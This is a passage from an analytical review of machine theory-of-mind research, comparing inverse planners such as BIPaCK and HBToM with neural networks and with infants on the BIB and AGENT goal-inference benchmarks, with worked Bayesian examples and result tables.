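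Γ is a possible path and g is the object at the end of it. R(g) is how much the agent values that object, C(Γ) is the effort the path takes, and Γ̂ is the selected path.

Suppose an object behind a low wall is worth 12 to the agent. Jumping the wall costs 5 and walking round it costs 9, so the planner chooses the jump, which leaves a net value of 7 instead of 3. If the wall is taller and the jump costs 14, walking round is the better choice. If there is no wall, a straight walk costing 4 is best. A path through the wall is never a candidate, because the physics engine treats walls as solid. ToMnet-G scored 5% on trials of that kind when they were missing from its training.

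BIPaCK does not know at first what an agent values or how much it minds effort. It works this out from the familiarisation videos, using a rule for how likely an observed path is:

P(Γ | R, C) ∝ exp(−β D(Γ, Γ̂))

D is the distance between the observed path and the planned one. The closer the planned path is to the observed one, the more probable the rewards and costs that produced it become. For the test video, BIPaCK plans a path using the rewards and costs it has inferred. Its surprise is the distance between that path and the agent's actual path, averaged over the values of R and C that are still plausible.

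In this formula, β controls how quickly the probability falls as an agent departs from the plan, and it has the same value for every agent. Seeing an agent wander can therefore change BIPaCK's estimate of what the agent values, but not its estimate of how reliably the agent plans. This doesn't lower BIPaCK's score on AGENT, because all the agents there are efficient. On BIB's irrational-agent sub-test, BIPaCK would probably keep predicting the direct route no matter how often the agent had failed to take it.

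### How HBToM learns about an agent

HBToM allows efficiency to differ between agents. It starts each episode with a prior (a set of initial probabilities) over which objects the agent tends to choose and how efficiently it moves. The prior on efficiency covers values from 0.2 to 0.8 for β, the efficiency parameter in the softmax rule. The costs come from A* search, a standard algorithm for finding the lowest-cost route to a target.

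The word "hierarchically" refers to the model's two levels. An agent's tendencies stay the same throughout an episode, and its goal in each trial depends on them. Evidence from one trial can therefore change the model's predictions for the next.

The arithmetic for preferences can be simple. Suppose there are two objects and the model initially treats every possible rate of choosing the first one as equally likely. After the agent has chosen that object in all eight familiarisation trials, the probability that it will do so again is 9/10, which leaves 1/10 for the other object. A new agent has no record, so its probability of choosing the other object is still 1/2. BIB's multi-agent task tests for this difference between the two agents.

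HBToM then combines three measures of surprise into one judgement of how plausible the test video is. A single measure would not be enough for all of BIB's tasks. A sudden change in the model's belief about the goal can reveal a turn towards the wrong object, but detecting a needless detour in a scene with one object requires considering how improbable the moves themselves are.

### An irrational agent, trial by trial

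In BIB's irrational-agent sub-test, one agent takes a curved path in all eight familiarisation trials even though no barrier is in its way, while another makes the same movements around a barrier. Both agents take an inefficient route at test.

Suppose that HBToM considers only β = 0.2 and β = 0.8, equally likely at first, and that each trial is a single choice between the lowest-cost route and one whose cost is 2 higher. An agent with β = 0.8 takes the higher-cost route with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.6) = 0.17, and an agent with β = 0.2 takes it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.4) = 0.40.

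The agent with no barrier takes the less efficient route every time. Each trial multiplies the odds in favour of β = 0.2 by 0.40 ÷ 0.17, or about 2.4. The average estimate of β falls from 0.50 to 0.38 after one trial, 0.29 after two and 0.20 after eight. The other agent makes the same movements, but its curve is the most efficient way round the barrier as calculated by A*, so the estimate of its β rises.

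| After eight trials | No barrier (irrational agent) | Barrier (efficient agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of β | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Probability of a costlier route at test | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Surprise at a costlier route (−ln of the probability) | 0.91 | 1.69 |

The detour at test is therefore much less surprising from the irrational agent, and HBToM gets the pair right, scoring 96.6% on this sub-test. The fall in β follows from the model's rules and fits the score, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not show it directly. They left plots of the model's beliefs about irrational agents to a "future version" of their paper.

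The example also shows that HBToM's explanation fits the agent's behavior only loosely. At β = 0.2, the most efficient route is still the most likely, with a probability of 0.60. HBToM models the agent as careless, heading for the object but often straying, whereas BIB's irrational agents consistently avoid walls that do not exist. An observer that considered the hypothesis that the agent is avoiding an unseen wall would predict the curve itself. HBToM lacks this hypothesis but still passes, because paired accuracy only requires the detour to be less surprising from one agent than from the other.

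### The case for explicit goals and costs

HBToM also scores 96.0% on efficiency and 99.7% on preference. Neural networks do about as well on the path and time controls, so the efficiency score doesn't set HBToM apart. It does better than they do on the other two tests, where the best networks reach 85.7% on irrational agent and 80.8% on preference, and no single network does well on both.

BIPaCK's advantage over ToMnet-G is also confined to the harder comparison, in which the test involves a scenario missing from training.

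Shu and colleagues attribute this to what the models represent. They conclude that a model must either learn or have built in an account of how agents plan, one that weighs rewards against costs and includes basic knowledge of objects and physics. A planner that compares costs can handle an unfamiliar obstacle if it can estimate the cost of getting past it, but a network that has learned to match movements to obstacles has no basis for a prediction.

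This explains the held-out result well, but mostly in terms of the effort that actions require. In AGENT's action-efficiency trials the agent has only one object to approach, so there is little doubt about its goal. The planner and the physics engine account for most of BIPaCK's performance there, and an observer that used them just to plan a route to the nearest object should score about as well. BIPaCK also differs from ToMnet-G in several ways. To find out which matters most, researchers could give ToMnet-G a rule that stops its predicted paths from entering walls, or let BIPaCK's planner route paths through them.

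HBToM's preference score is better evidence about goals, because the nearest-object observer would get only about 50% on that task.

### Objections to the comparison with neural networks

**The models do not have to interpret the video.** When they introduced BIB, Gandhi and colleagues wrote that extending Shu and colleagues' approach to it was "not straightforward" because the approach needed features that BIB did not provide. Stojnic and colleagues later explained that part of the problem is that a video does not identify which shapes are agents and which are objects. HBToM avoids this problem by reading the data files that accompany BIB's videos. These files list the contents of every frame under headings such as agents, objects, walls, key and lock. An infant watching the same video has to work out which shape is the agent from how it moves.

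The objection is fair about the limits of the two models, but it does not explain why they beat the neural networks, for which clean input was evidently not enough. IRENE reads the same files as HBToM and still fails the preference task, and ToMnet-G does badly on held-out trials even though it receives a ready-made graph of the scene.

**The models can only consider certain goals.** BIPaCK assumes that the agent's goal is an object, and preferences in HBToM are also among objects. Because neither model considers locations as possible goals, neither can make BC-MLP's mistake of tying an agent's preference to a location.

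Adding places to the list of possible goals and letting Bayes' rule decide would be easy, but it would not help much on BIB's preference task. The preferred object stays in roughly the same part of the grid through all eight familiarisation trials, so "it wants the red object" and "it wants to be over there" explain the agent's behaviour almost equally well. The trials would barely change the relative probabilities of the two explanations, and the model's answer at test would depend on which one its designers had made more likely beforehand. Some of the 99.7% therefore comes from an assumption about goals that is unrelated to efficiency. Infants may begin with a similar assumption.

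**HBToM's surprise measure was tuned on episodes similar to the test.** In *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto and colleagues decline to compare IRENE with HBToM because they object to HBToM's strong assumptions and "tailored" way of measuring surprise. The networks use their prediction error, whereas HBToM uses a plausibility score from logistic regression, a simple statistical method that learns how much weight to give each input. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned these classifiers on 220 synthetic episodes that resemble BIB's evaluation set.

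This is the most serious of the three objections. A classifier needs examples of both plausible and implausible videos to learn to distinguish them, but BIB's background training includes only plausible ones.

HBToM's classifiers are logistic regressions with three inputs, so each has four adjustable numbers, one weight for each input and a constant. These are far too few to store routes, goals or the habits of particular agents. The classifiers can learn which kind of surprise to weight most heavily, but the surprise values themselves have to come from the planner and the inferences about the agent. The practice may well have raised HBToM's scores, so it would be unsafe to rank HBToM directly above IRENE on the strength of a few points. However, it is hard to see how fitting four numbers could make a model with no record of preferences score 99.7%. A comparison could avoid the dispute by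 fixing one measure of surprise in advance, such as the improbability of the agent's least likely move, and applying it to every task.

### Does the planner succeed because it matches the videos?

Another worry is that both models' success might show only that their planners resemble the process that generated the videos. In both benchmarks, the designers made agents that take efficient routes, and other researchers (or, for AGENT, the same ones) built models that assume efficient routes.

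A model can be much more accurate when its assumptions match how the agents behave. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* compares neural networks with an inverse planner on simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places by nearly the shortest path. The planner's rule for how likely each step is closely fits the way the simulator produces the paths, so the paper treats the planner's accuracy as an approximate upper limit rather than a competing result. With the whole path in view, the planner identifies the right destination 93.1% of the time and the best network 55.6%. Some of that gap arises because the network averages over all the steps of a path, which dilutes the last one. With only half of the path in view, the network is slightly ahead, at 36.3% to 34.8%, because the path gives less information about the destination and what the network has learned about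 the pedestrian's habits matters more.

BIPaCK and HBToM also match their benchmarks, but more loosely. AGENT's paths come from hand-written waypoints, not a planner, so BIPaCK cannot be running the program that made them. Both are instead based on similar ideas of what a sensible agent would do. The adults who rated AGENT's videos had similar expectations, which is some evidence that the model has not merely recovered its designers' habits. In BIB, HBToM's A* search probably finds much the same routes as whatever procedure moved the efficient agents. HBToM models inefficient agents incorrectly, as the episode above showed, but still scores 96.6% on them. Its synthetic practice episodes make it hard to tell how much of that score reflects robustness.

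More direct evidence comes from an earlier inverse planner by HBToM's lead author. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) tests this planner on agents that do not plan the way it assumes. In one setting, an agent crosses a maze of locked doors to collect one of three gems, so a random guess is right a third of the time. The scores below show how often the planner's best guess was correct when the agent was three-quarters of the way through.

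| Who produced the paths | Maze with gems (3 goals) | Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that plan as the observer assumes | 73% | 87% |
| Optimal agents | 80% | 80% |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning, with random errors | 58% | 82% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |

In the maze, the planner does better on optimal agents and on people than on agents built to its own specification (the top row), so a match between planner and agent is not all that matters. The agents' actual efficiency seems to help it most there. In another test, its accuracy reached 90% on agents with a better sense of distances in the maze than it assumed. In the blocks task, its accuracy fell to 43% on agents with a cruder way of judging their progress, though such erratic behaviour would be hard for any observer to interpret.

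The sample was very small, at five people, and the puzzles they solved gave them every reason to be efficient. Still, the results suggest that an inverse planner can work despite a fair amount of error about how an agent plans, as long as the agent mostly heads for its goal efficiently. That fits the theoretical result that a wrong but positive β does little harm. Other mistakes matter more, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to wrong rewards. Paired accuracy misses much of this error, since a model can infer the wrong rewards and still rank two videos correctly.

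How a model represents an agent's mistakes also matters. The 2020 paper asked eight people to infer goals from ten paths, six of which included backtracking or failure. Inferences from the paper's own planner, which assumes that agents sometimes plan badly but then stick to the plan, correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a model with softmax noise on each move. A softmax agent may undo a step at random, so that model treated turning back as weaker evidence of a different goal than people did. HBToM also uses softmax noise, but BIB doesn't test this weakness because none of its agents changes course halfway.

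### What the models are given and what they work out

HBToM still infers goals even though its planner matches the videos. To predict that an agent will go to the red object in a new layout, it infers the agent's preference from eight trials and calculates a route that did not appear in them. This meets the definition of goal inference used here. The built-in efficiency assumption is not a defect, because it is true of the agents in the videos. On the teleological account, infants also succeed because they correctly assume that agents act efficiently.

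HBToM considers only positive values of β, so it assumes that every agent prefers lower-cost moves to higher-cost ones, at least slightly. It can infer from familiarisation videos that an agent is less efficient than most, but no video can overturn this assumption. BIPaCK is even more constrained, because its planner always maximises reward minus cost.

Later systems have automated other parts of the design. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes its own model of an agent, including whether to represent beliefs as well as goals, and adjusts the model as it goes. Its inverse planning still assumes that the agent acts rationally given the beliefs and goals in the model.

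Fixing β at 0.8 for every agent would show how much HBToM's accuracy depends on learning about each agent. Accuracy should stay mostly the same on the path control and the preference task. It should fall to about 50% on the irrational-agent sub-test, because the same detour would be equally surprising whichever agent took it.

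## Observers trained on more than efficient agents

HBToM can conclude that an agent is careless because its designers gave it a range of values for β. The BIB networks would have had to learn that agents can be careless from their training data, which contained no inefficient agents. If every agent in the training data is efficient, an observer that treats efficiency as a universal rule makes the same predictions as one that treats it as a trait of each agent. Only a mixed population can distinguish these two observers, and Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnets on several such populations.

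### Random agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues' simplest agents had no goals. Each agent had a fixed probability of making each of five moves (up, down, left, right or staying put), whatever the map looked like. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, as they did the planning agents' rewards. When the distribution's parameter α was 0.01, an agent made the same move almost every time, and its moves varied much more when α was 3. For each value of α, they trained a ToMnet on 1,000 agents. The network received one move from each of up to ten past episodes and predicted the agent's first move on a new map.

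The best possible prediction follows a simple formula. If the agent has made move a on n out of N occasions, then:

P(a) = (n + α) ÷ (N + 5α)

Before any observations, every move has a probability of 0.20. After the agent goes left once, the probability that it will go left again is 0.96 for α = 0.01 but only 0.25 for α = 3. The ToMnets learned to approximate these ideal predictions for the kinds of agents they trained on. They predicted other kinds less accurately because they adjusted their predictions too much or too little after the same move.

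A ToMnet trained on both kinds of agent learned to tell them apart, so training on a mixture can teach a network that predictability varies between agents. This takes little evidence. Under the formula, an observer that starts out undecided should assign the predictable kind a probability of 0.79 after two identical moves and 0.05 after two different ones. The experiment does not involve efficiency, because a random agent's moves do not depend on walls or objects.

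### Agents that avoid long walks

Rabinowitz and colleagues also varied the planning agents by giving 20% of them a penalty of 0.5 per move, fifty times the usual penalty. With the usual penalty, an agent whose favourite object is worth almost 1 would take a worthless one instead only if the favourite were about 100 steps farther away, which never happens on these small maps. With the larger penalty, the limit is two steps, so the agent usually takes the nearest object.

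The ToMnet received up to five of an agent's complete past episodes. If the agent had walked a long way to an object, the network predicted that the agent would seek the same object from anywhere on a new map. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the network mostly predicted that the agent would take a nearby object again.

A rough calculation supports this caution. A high-cost agent almost always takes the nearest of the four objects, while an ordinary agent's favourite is the nearest about a quarter of the time. If a fifth of agents are high-cost, the probability that an agent is one of them after a single short trip is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.50. After a single long trip, that probability is close to zero.

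The nearest-object observer would be right about the agents with a high movement penalty but often wrong about the others. The ToMnet learned which agents the nearest-object rule fits, and so learned that agents differ in how much effort they will make for something they like. But every agent in this population still took the shortest route to the object it chose, so the network could still treat short routes as a universal rule.

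### Blind agents and agents without memory

Short routes were no longer universal when Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents controlled by neural networks. These agents earned the most by reaching a subgoal and then their preferred object. There were three types:

- **Blind** agents could not see the map and knew only their own previous moves and rewards.
- **Memoryless** agents saw the 5-by-5 area around them but remembered nothing.
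- **Memory-equipped** agents saw the same area and could remember what they had seen.

The ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents, without labels for their types, and tested on 120 others. Given five past episodes, it predicted that a blind agent would keep going until it hit a wall and then turn. It predicted that agents without memory would take whatever objects they came across, and that agents with memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

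An observer that assumed efficient motion would not predict that an agent will walk into a wall. Of all the ToMnet experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a network can learn efficiency as a trait of the agent. However, the evidence consists of example predictions rather than a score for how well the network judged efficiency. The new agents also belonged to the same three types, so the experiment does not show how the network would respond to an unfamiliar kind of inefficiency, such as avoiding a wall that isn't there.

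### Looking for the goal inside the network

With these populations, Rabinowitz and colleagues could also search better for a record of the agent's goal. At first, they could see no structure in the eight numbers of the character embedding. They then added an information bottleneck, a penalty for storing information about the agent, so that the network tends to keep only what improves its predictions. Four of the eight numbers remained in use. Two separated the three types of agent, and the other two separated agents by preferred object.

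For blind agents, the two numbers for the preferred object stayed at their default values. This is the right result, because a blind agent cannot steer towards an object it prefers, so its preference cannot be inferred from its path. The same thing happened in the corridor at β = 0. In another experiment on agents with different fields of view, the embedding again stored preferences separately from how much the agents could see.

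This is better evidence of a goal record than Hein and Diepold's tests of VT's internal activity, where most episodes had only one goal object. It also shows that the network records an agent's goal separately from how capably the agent pursues it, which a population of efficient agents could not show.

Finding this information in the embedding does not prove that the network's predictions depend on it. Rabinowitz and colleagues came closer to showing such dependence for a different trait. The memoryless agents fell into two unplanned clusters. When they gave the prediction network the average embedding of each cluster, it predicted that one group would follow the walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Researchers could test goals in a similar way by swapping only the two preference numbers between agents and checking whether the predicted destination changed.

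### Objects that move out of sight

In a false-belief test, Rabinowitz and colleagues made an agent leave its preferred object to reach a subgoal. The objects sometimes swapped places in the meantime. When the agent couldn't see the swap, it was as likely as before to head back to the old location. The ToMnet predicted this pattern even when its training included no swaps.

The trip back is efficient given what the agent has seen, but wasteful given where the object now is. An observer that judged efficiency only by the true layout could wrongly conclude that the agent wanted something else. The ToMnet avoided this mistake, but it could have done so without representing beliefs, just by learning that distant changes have little effect on an agent's next move.

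### Learning a demonstrator's biases

A ToMnet does not have to output an agent's rewards. Shah and colleagues tried to recover the rewards of agents with unknown biases, using 14-by-14 gridworlds in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator: an optimal planner, five biased planners, and a noisy version of each. The underconfident planner took long detours around bad squares that it was unlikely to slip into. One of the planners that overvalued immediate rewards accounted for this bias by taking a longer route to avoid being diverted by them.

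Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a neural network built to imitate the steps of value iteration, to learn how a demonstrator plans. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts the demonstrator's moves. They could adjust either the network or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the predicted moves matched the demonstrator's.

They still needed the assumptions described earlier to rule out reversed rewards, and they tried two versions of the method. One used known rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 maps. The other relies on the demonstrator being close to optimal. For that version, they first trained the planner on simulated optimal agents and then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

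They scored the inferred rewards by giving them to an optimal planner and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the planner earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed. The table shows both results as percentages.

| Method | Reward earned, average over twelve demonstrators | Moves predicted correctly, optimal demonstrator |
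|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0 | 61.3 |
| Assume softmax noise | 79.7 | 59.8 |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5 | 62.0 |
| Learn both together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| Learn both together, with no such start | 2.6 | 72.4 |

The method in the last row predicted moves best, yet its inferred rewards were almost useless. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for this, and here ordinary training produced it. The network might still have stored information about goals in a form that only its own planner could use. BIB and AGENT also score predictions in changed surroundings, so a model could score well on them without having a usable account of what the agent wants.

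Shah and colleagues were disappointed with learned planners overall, concluding that the loss from using an approximate planner "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the biases. For the optimal demonstrator, inference with an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the learned planner with some known rewards. The exact planner also did better for all five biased demonstrators without noise. But it earned only 8.7% for the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators, well below the learned planners. Their conclusion therefore fits noisy demonstrators less well than those that move without random errors, like the agents in BIB and AGENT.

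Shah and colleagues suggest why assuming that a demonstrator is optimal often works even when the demonstrator is biased. If the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square and stays there, the observer can identify that square even if the route was strange.

A bias can even make a goal easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent near a hole moves away from it whatever its rewards are, so an observer cannot infer the rewards from that move. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer that knows about the optimism can learn more from this agent than from the rational one. This supports the earlier point that efficiency is only one possible link between goals and actions.

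### Pretrained models and the reaching study

Pretrained models learn from huge collections of text, images or video, which show people and animals acting both efficiently and inefficiently. There appears to be no published test of a pretrained video or vision-language model on BIB or AGENT. The nearest controlled study is in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, which tests eight vision-language models alongside the small networks described earlier.

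Treger and Ullman made 200 short videos based on Woodward's reaching study. In half, an animate actor, such as a girl or a dog, approached one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum pushed an inanimate actor, such as a ball, towards one of the objects. The objects then swapped places, and the models chose which of two pictures showed what would happen next. The correct picture showed an animate actor going to the same object as before, or an inanimate actor going to the same side. Two hundred adults each judged one video.

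The table shows how often people and models predicted that the actor would follow the object, calculated from the accuracy scores. The newest of these models date from early 2026 and have since been superseded.

| | Animate actor | Inanimate actor |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% |
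| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% |

Treger and Ullman conclude that the models could identify animate actors, with an average accuracy of 98%, but did not infer from this how those actors would behave. This describes the last four models well, but the other four all predicted object-following much more often for animate actors. Claude Opus 4.6 usually predicted that animate actors would return to the same side, but its predictions still differed by 31 percentage points between the two conditions.

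The pendulum could also explain that difference. It appeared only with inanimate actors, so a model could have predicted the same push again without considering whether the actor was alive. As in the original reaching study, both possible moves were direct, so the test offers no evidence about efficiency. It offers some evidence about goals, though a model could pass by remembering the last object the actor touched.

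An earlier text-only version, *Do LLMs selectively encode the goal of an agent's reach?*, reports less stable behaviour in two language models. The models treated purposeful reaches differently from accidents and from the movements of inanimate objects, but their bias differed from that of people and changed when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing the meaning.

Researchers could give video models a test closer to BIB, because they can measure the models' prediction errors directly. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) uses violation of expectation to test V-JEPA, a model trained on natural videos to predict an internal representation of the hidden parts of a scene rather than their pixels. V-JEPA distinguished possible physical events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing, but the tests did not cover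 agents' goals.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports that V-JEPA models' surprise follows very similar patterns in possible and impossible videos, so comparing average surprise is highly sensitive to noise. The same problem could affect a BIB test, because paired accuracy counts even a tiny difference in surprise as a success.

### Inferring effort, strength and conflict

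Some tests of pretrained models do involve the effort that actions take. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) showed models pictures of an astronaut's path across different terrains to a care package. The models had to infer how hard each terrain was to cross and how much the astronaut valued each package. These inferences require assuming that the astronaut acts efficiently, so that a detour around a terrain suggests it is hard to cross.

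The judgements of GPT-4V, Claude 3 and three smaller models were only weakly related to people's. Most of the models also had trouble counting the packages, so the weak relationship may be due to errors in interpreting the picture rather than in reasoning about effort. These models are now several generations old.

*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses animations in which an agent's path can be a poor guide to its goal. Two agents of varying strength, each with a limited view, move around a surface and push or pull objects. In some videos, they drag the same circle towards different landmarks. An agent may try as hard as it can to go one way while its opponent pulls it the other way, so an observer that looked only for short routes would miss its goal.

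Adults identified the right goal from 36 possibilities 78% of the time. The most accurate model was SIMPLE, an inverse planner that uses a physics engine and also infers how strong each agent is. Gemini 2.5 Pro (a pretrained vision-language model) and a graph network trained on these animations were less accurate.

The graph network often misclassified the tug-of-war as cooperation, probably because two agents attached to the same object move together in both cases. It did not identify the relationship correctly in any of the competitive videos. SIMPLE identified 59% of the goals in these videos correctly, compared with 76% for people. Its explicit planner helped it recognise a conflict, but often did not help it identify each agent's goal.

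### Checking predictions against inferences

A model that understands how goals lead to actions should be able to predict actions from goals and infer goals from actions. Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-4o on both with a short story. John stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. In some questions, the model was given John's likes and beliefs and had to predict which container he would choose. In others, it was given his choice and had to infer his likes, his beliefs or both.

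Suppose the box holds apples, the basket holds oranges, and John knows this. If he walks to the basket, a model that expects people to save effort should infer that he probably likes oranges enough to make the trip, or dislikes apples. But the test does not require human-like assumptions, so a model that expected people to prefer long walks could also pass, as long as its inferences about John matched its predictions. An observer with β = −1 in the corridor likewise reasons consistently from a false assumption.

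Muchovej and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out which inferences GPT-4o's own predictions implied, and compared them with the inferences it gave directly. The two sets of inferences did not correlate positively. In a second story, about a film festival with one screening in 5 minutes and another in 90, the correlation was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs. GPT-4o's answers to the two stories were also inconsistent with each other, although both stories had the same logical structure.

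The result depends partly on how strict the test is. Muchovej and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o, given the mental state it had inferred, would predict the choice John had made. In the film story, it did in 81% to 89% of cases. A fuller account, *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), treats less than near-perfect agreement as a failure, because many different mental states could explain either choice. The correlation of 0.57 still suggests that GPT-4o connected desires and actions with some consistency in the film story, but this consistency did not carry over to the story about fruit.

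## Infants tested on the benchmark's own videos

BIB's designers took the benchmark's correct answers from earlier infant studies, most of which used live actors or animations seen from the front. It was unclear whether infants would respond the same way to plain shapes on a grid seen from above. Stojnic and colleagues, a team that includes BIB's designers, tested this with 11-month-olds. The infants' responses clearly matched the benchmark's answers on two of the six tasks and were inconclusive on the other four.

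### Six tasks, two clear answers

The infants watched at home over Zoom while their caretakers kept their own eyes closed. An experimenter who did not know which video was playing recorded when each infant looked at the screen. Each video froze once the agent reached an object, and the last frame stayed up until the infant had looked away for two seconds, up to a maximum of sixty seconds. The infants had no background training, only the eight familiarisation trials.

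In the first experiment, 26 infants took the efficiency task, the preference task or both. The second experiment included all six tasks and 58 infants, 32 of whom completed all six. Stojnic and colleagues registered their plan for the second experiment in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the best result.

The researchers chose the clearest examples of each task. In the preference test, the two objects were equally far from the agent, so a nearest-object rule would favour neither. In the second experiment's efficiency test, the efficient journey took as long as the detour, as in the time control.

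The table shows the results. The p value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if infants had no real tendency either way. Researchers usually call a result reliable if its p value is below .05.

| BIB task | Infants | What they looked at longer | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient agent, first experiment | 24 | The detour | .016 |
| Efficient agent, second experiment | 47 | The detour | .008 |
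| Preference, first experiment | 24 | The move to the other object | .040 |
| Preference, second experiment | 48 | The move to the other object | .049 |
| Irrational agent | 49 | No reliable difference | .119 |
| Multi-agent | 49 | No reliable difference | .071 |
| Inaccessible goal | 47 | No reliable difference | .891 |
| Instrumental action | 48 | No reliable difference | .853 |

The article reports an F statistic of 2.60 for the first efficiency result, which would imply a p value of about .12 instead of the reported .016. The two numbers agree if 2.60 is a t statistic. The same effect also appeared in the larger second experiment. The preference result only just reached significance, but it did so in both experiments.

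Of the five networks compared earlier, only VT passes both of these tasks. On the preference task, the infants expected the agent to follow the object, whereas BC-MLP predicted that the agent would return to the same place.

### Why the other tasks are hard to interpret

When infants look equally long at two videos, they may lack the expectation, or something in the videos may have hidden it. In the multi-agent task, they looked somewhat longer at the *expected* video. A new actor appeared only in that video and may have held their attention by being new. Gandhi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which infants of 9 and 13 months tied a preference to a particular actor. Stojnic and colleagues note that this earlier experiment showed the new actor in both test events.

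In the instrumental task, infants had no reason to know what the key was for. Earlier studies used actions that infants understood, such as pulling a cloth to bring a toy closer, or let them handle a new tool first. Stojnic and colleagues also found, in an analysis they added after seeing the data, that the amount of familiarisation may have mattered. Twenty-one infants had lost half their initial interest by the end of familiarisation, and they looked longer at the needless trip to the key (7.14 seconds, against 5.25 for the direct route). The other 27 tended to look longer at the direct route (10.00 seconds, against 8.83 for the trip to the key).

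The inaccessible-goal task matters most for goal inference because it requires an observer to apply an agent's preference in a new layout. Infants showed no sign of doing so. Stojnic and colleagues suggest that the infants may have mistaken the new arrangement of barriers for a different place, where the agent's old goal need not apply. Seeing an enclosed object may itself also have surprised them.

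The infants therefore showed a preference-based expectation only when nothing had changed except the positions of the two objects. Like VT, they could have formed this expectation by remembering which object the agent touched last.

### The answer key for irrational agents

On BIB's irrational-agent sub-test, a model is correct if its surprise at a detour is greater when the agent was previously efficient than when the agent has always taken needless detours. Gandhi and colleagues justify this criterion by citing two infant studies, the jumping-circle experiment and Liu and Spelke (2017), as evidence that infants form no expectations about an agent that was inefficient from the start.

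In one experiment in Liu and Spelke's paper, infants had no expectations about such an agent, but in another they expected it to be efficient as soon as it met a new obstacle. An early draft of the infant study predicted that infants would have no expectation, but the published version treats both outcomes as possible.

The new data do not distinguish between them. Infants did not look reliably longer at the irrational agent's detour than at its efficient path (p = .119). But the difference between their responses to the two agents was not reliable either (p = .484), so a reliable result for only one agent does not establish that infants treated the two differently.

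The draft also reports average looking times, in seconds, for infants who took both tasks. The bottom row combines the two groups, weighted by size.

| Task seen first | Efficient agent, efficient path | Efficient agent, detour | Irrational agent, efficient path | Irrational agent, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient agent (23 infants) | 7.89 | 11.51 | 7.32 | 7.74 |
| Irrational agent (22 infants) | 7.74 | 9.24 | 8.32 | 11.05 |
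| Combined | 7.8 | 10.4 | 7.8 | 9.4 |

Overall, infants looked 2.6 seconds longer at the detour when the agent had been efficient and 1.5 seconds longer when it had not. The difference of about 1 second is in the direction that BIB's answer key requires, but the p value implies that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 seconds in the opposite direction to 4 seconds in the expected one. Infants might therefore make no distinction between the agents or a large one. If the true difference were 1 second, a study would need roughly sixteen times as many infants to have a good chance of detecting it.

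Stojnic and colleagues suggest that infants who saw the efficient agent first found it easier to tell the two agents apart afterwards. But in both groups the effect was larger in whichever task came first, so infants may simply have responded less the second time. In the first task alone, infants looked 3.6 seconds longer at the detour when the agent was efficient and 2.7 seconds longer when it was irrational, a small difference for groups of this size.

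This uncertainty makes it risky to call a high score on the sub-test "infant-like". An observer that expects every agent to be efficient would score about 50%. If infants share this default expectation, a model that scores 50% resembles them more closely than HBToM, which scores 96.6%. If infants adjust their expectations to the agent's history, HBToM is closer. The score is still useful because it measures whether a model's surprise depends on how an agent behaved before, but it can't yet be treated as a measure of similarity to infants.

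Hein and Diepold's comparison of VT with the infants has this problem. VT's surprise tends to be higher for the irrational agent's detour than for the efficient agent's, which they describe as closer to the infants' intuitions than the benchmark's own answer. However, BIB's pair compares the same detour by two agents, while the infants saw each agent take two different paths. In BIB's comparison, the infants looked slightly longer at the efficient agent's detour (10.4 seconds) than at the irrational agent's (9.4 seconds). A better parallel is that VT's average surprise was nearly the same for both agents.

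### Two conflicting reports about the networks

In 2021, Gandhi and colleagues concluded that their networks "over-generalized" efficiency to agents that had acted inefficiently. But in 2023, Stojnic and colleagues tested networks of the same three designs and concluded that the networks predicted efficient action only from agents that had acted efficiently before.

The 2021 paper compared the same detour by the two agents. BC-RNN and Video-RNN scored near chance, so the detour surprised them about equally whichever agent took it. The 2023 paper instead compared an efficient path with a detour by the same agent. According to the draft, the networks were more surprised when the irrational agent took the efficient path than when it took the detour.

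Both findings could be true of one network. Suppose its average errors were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Efficient path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient agent | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Irrational agent | 0.6 | 0.5 |

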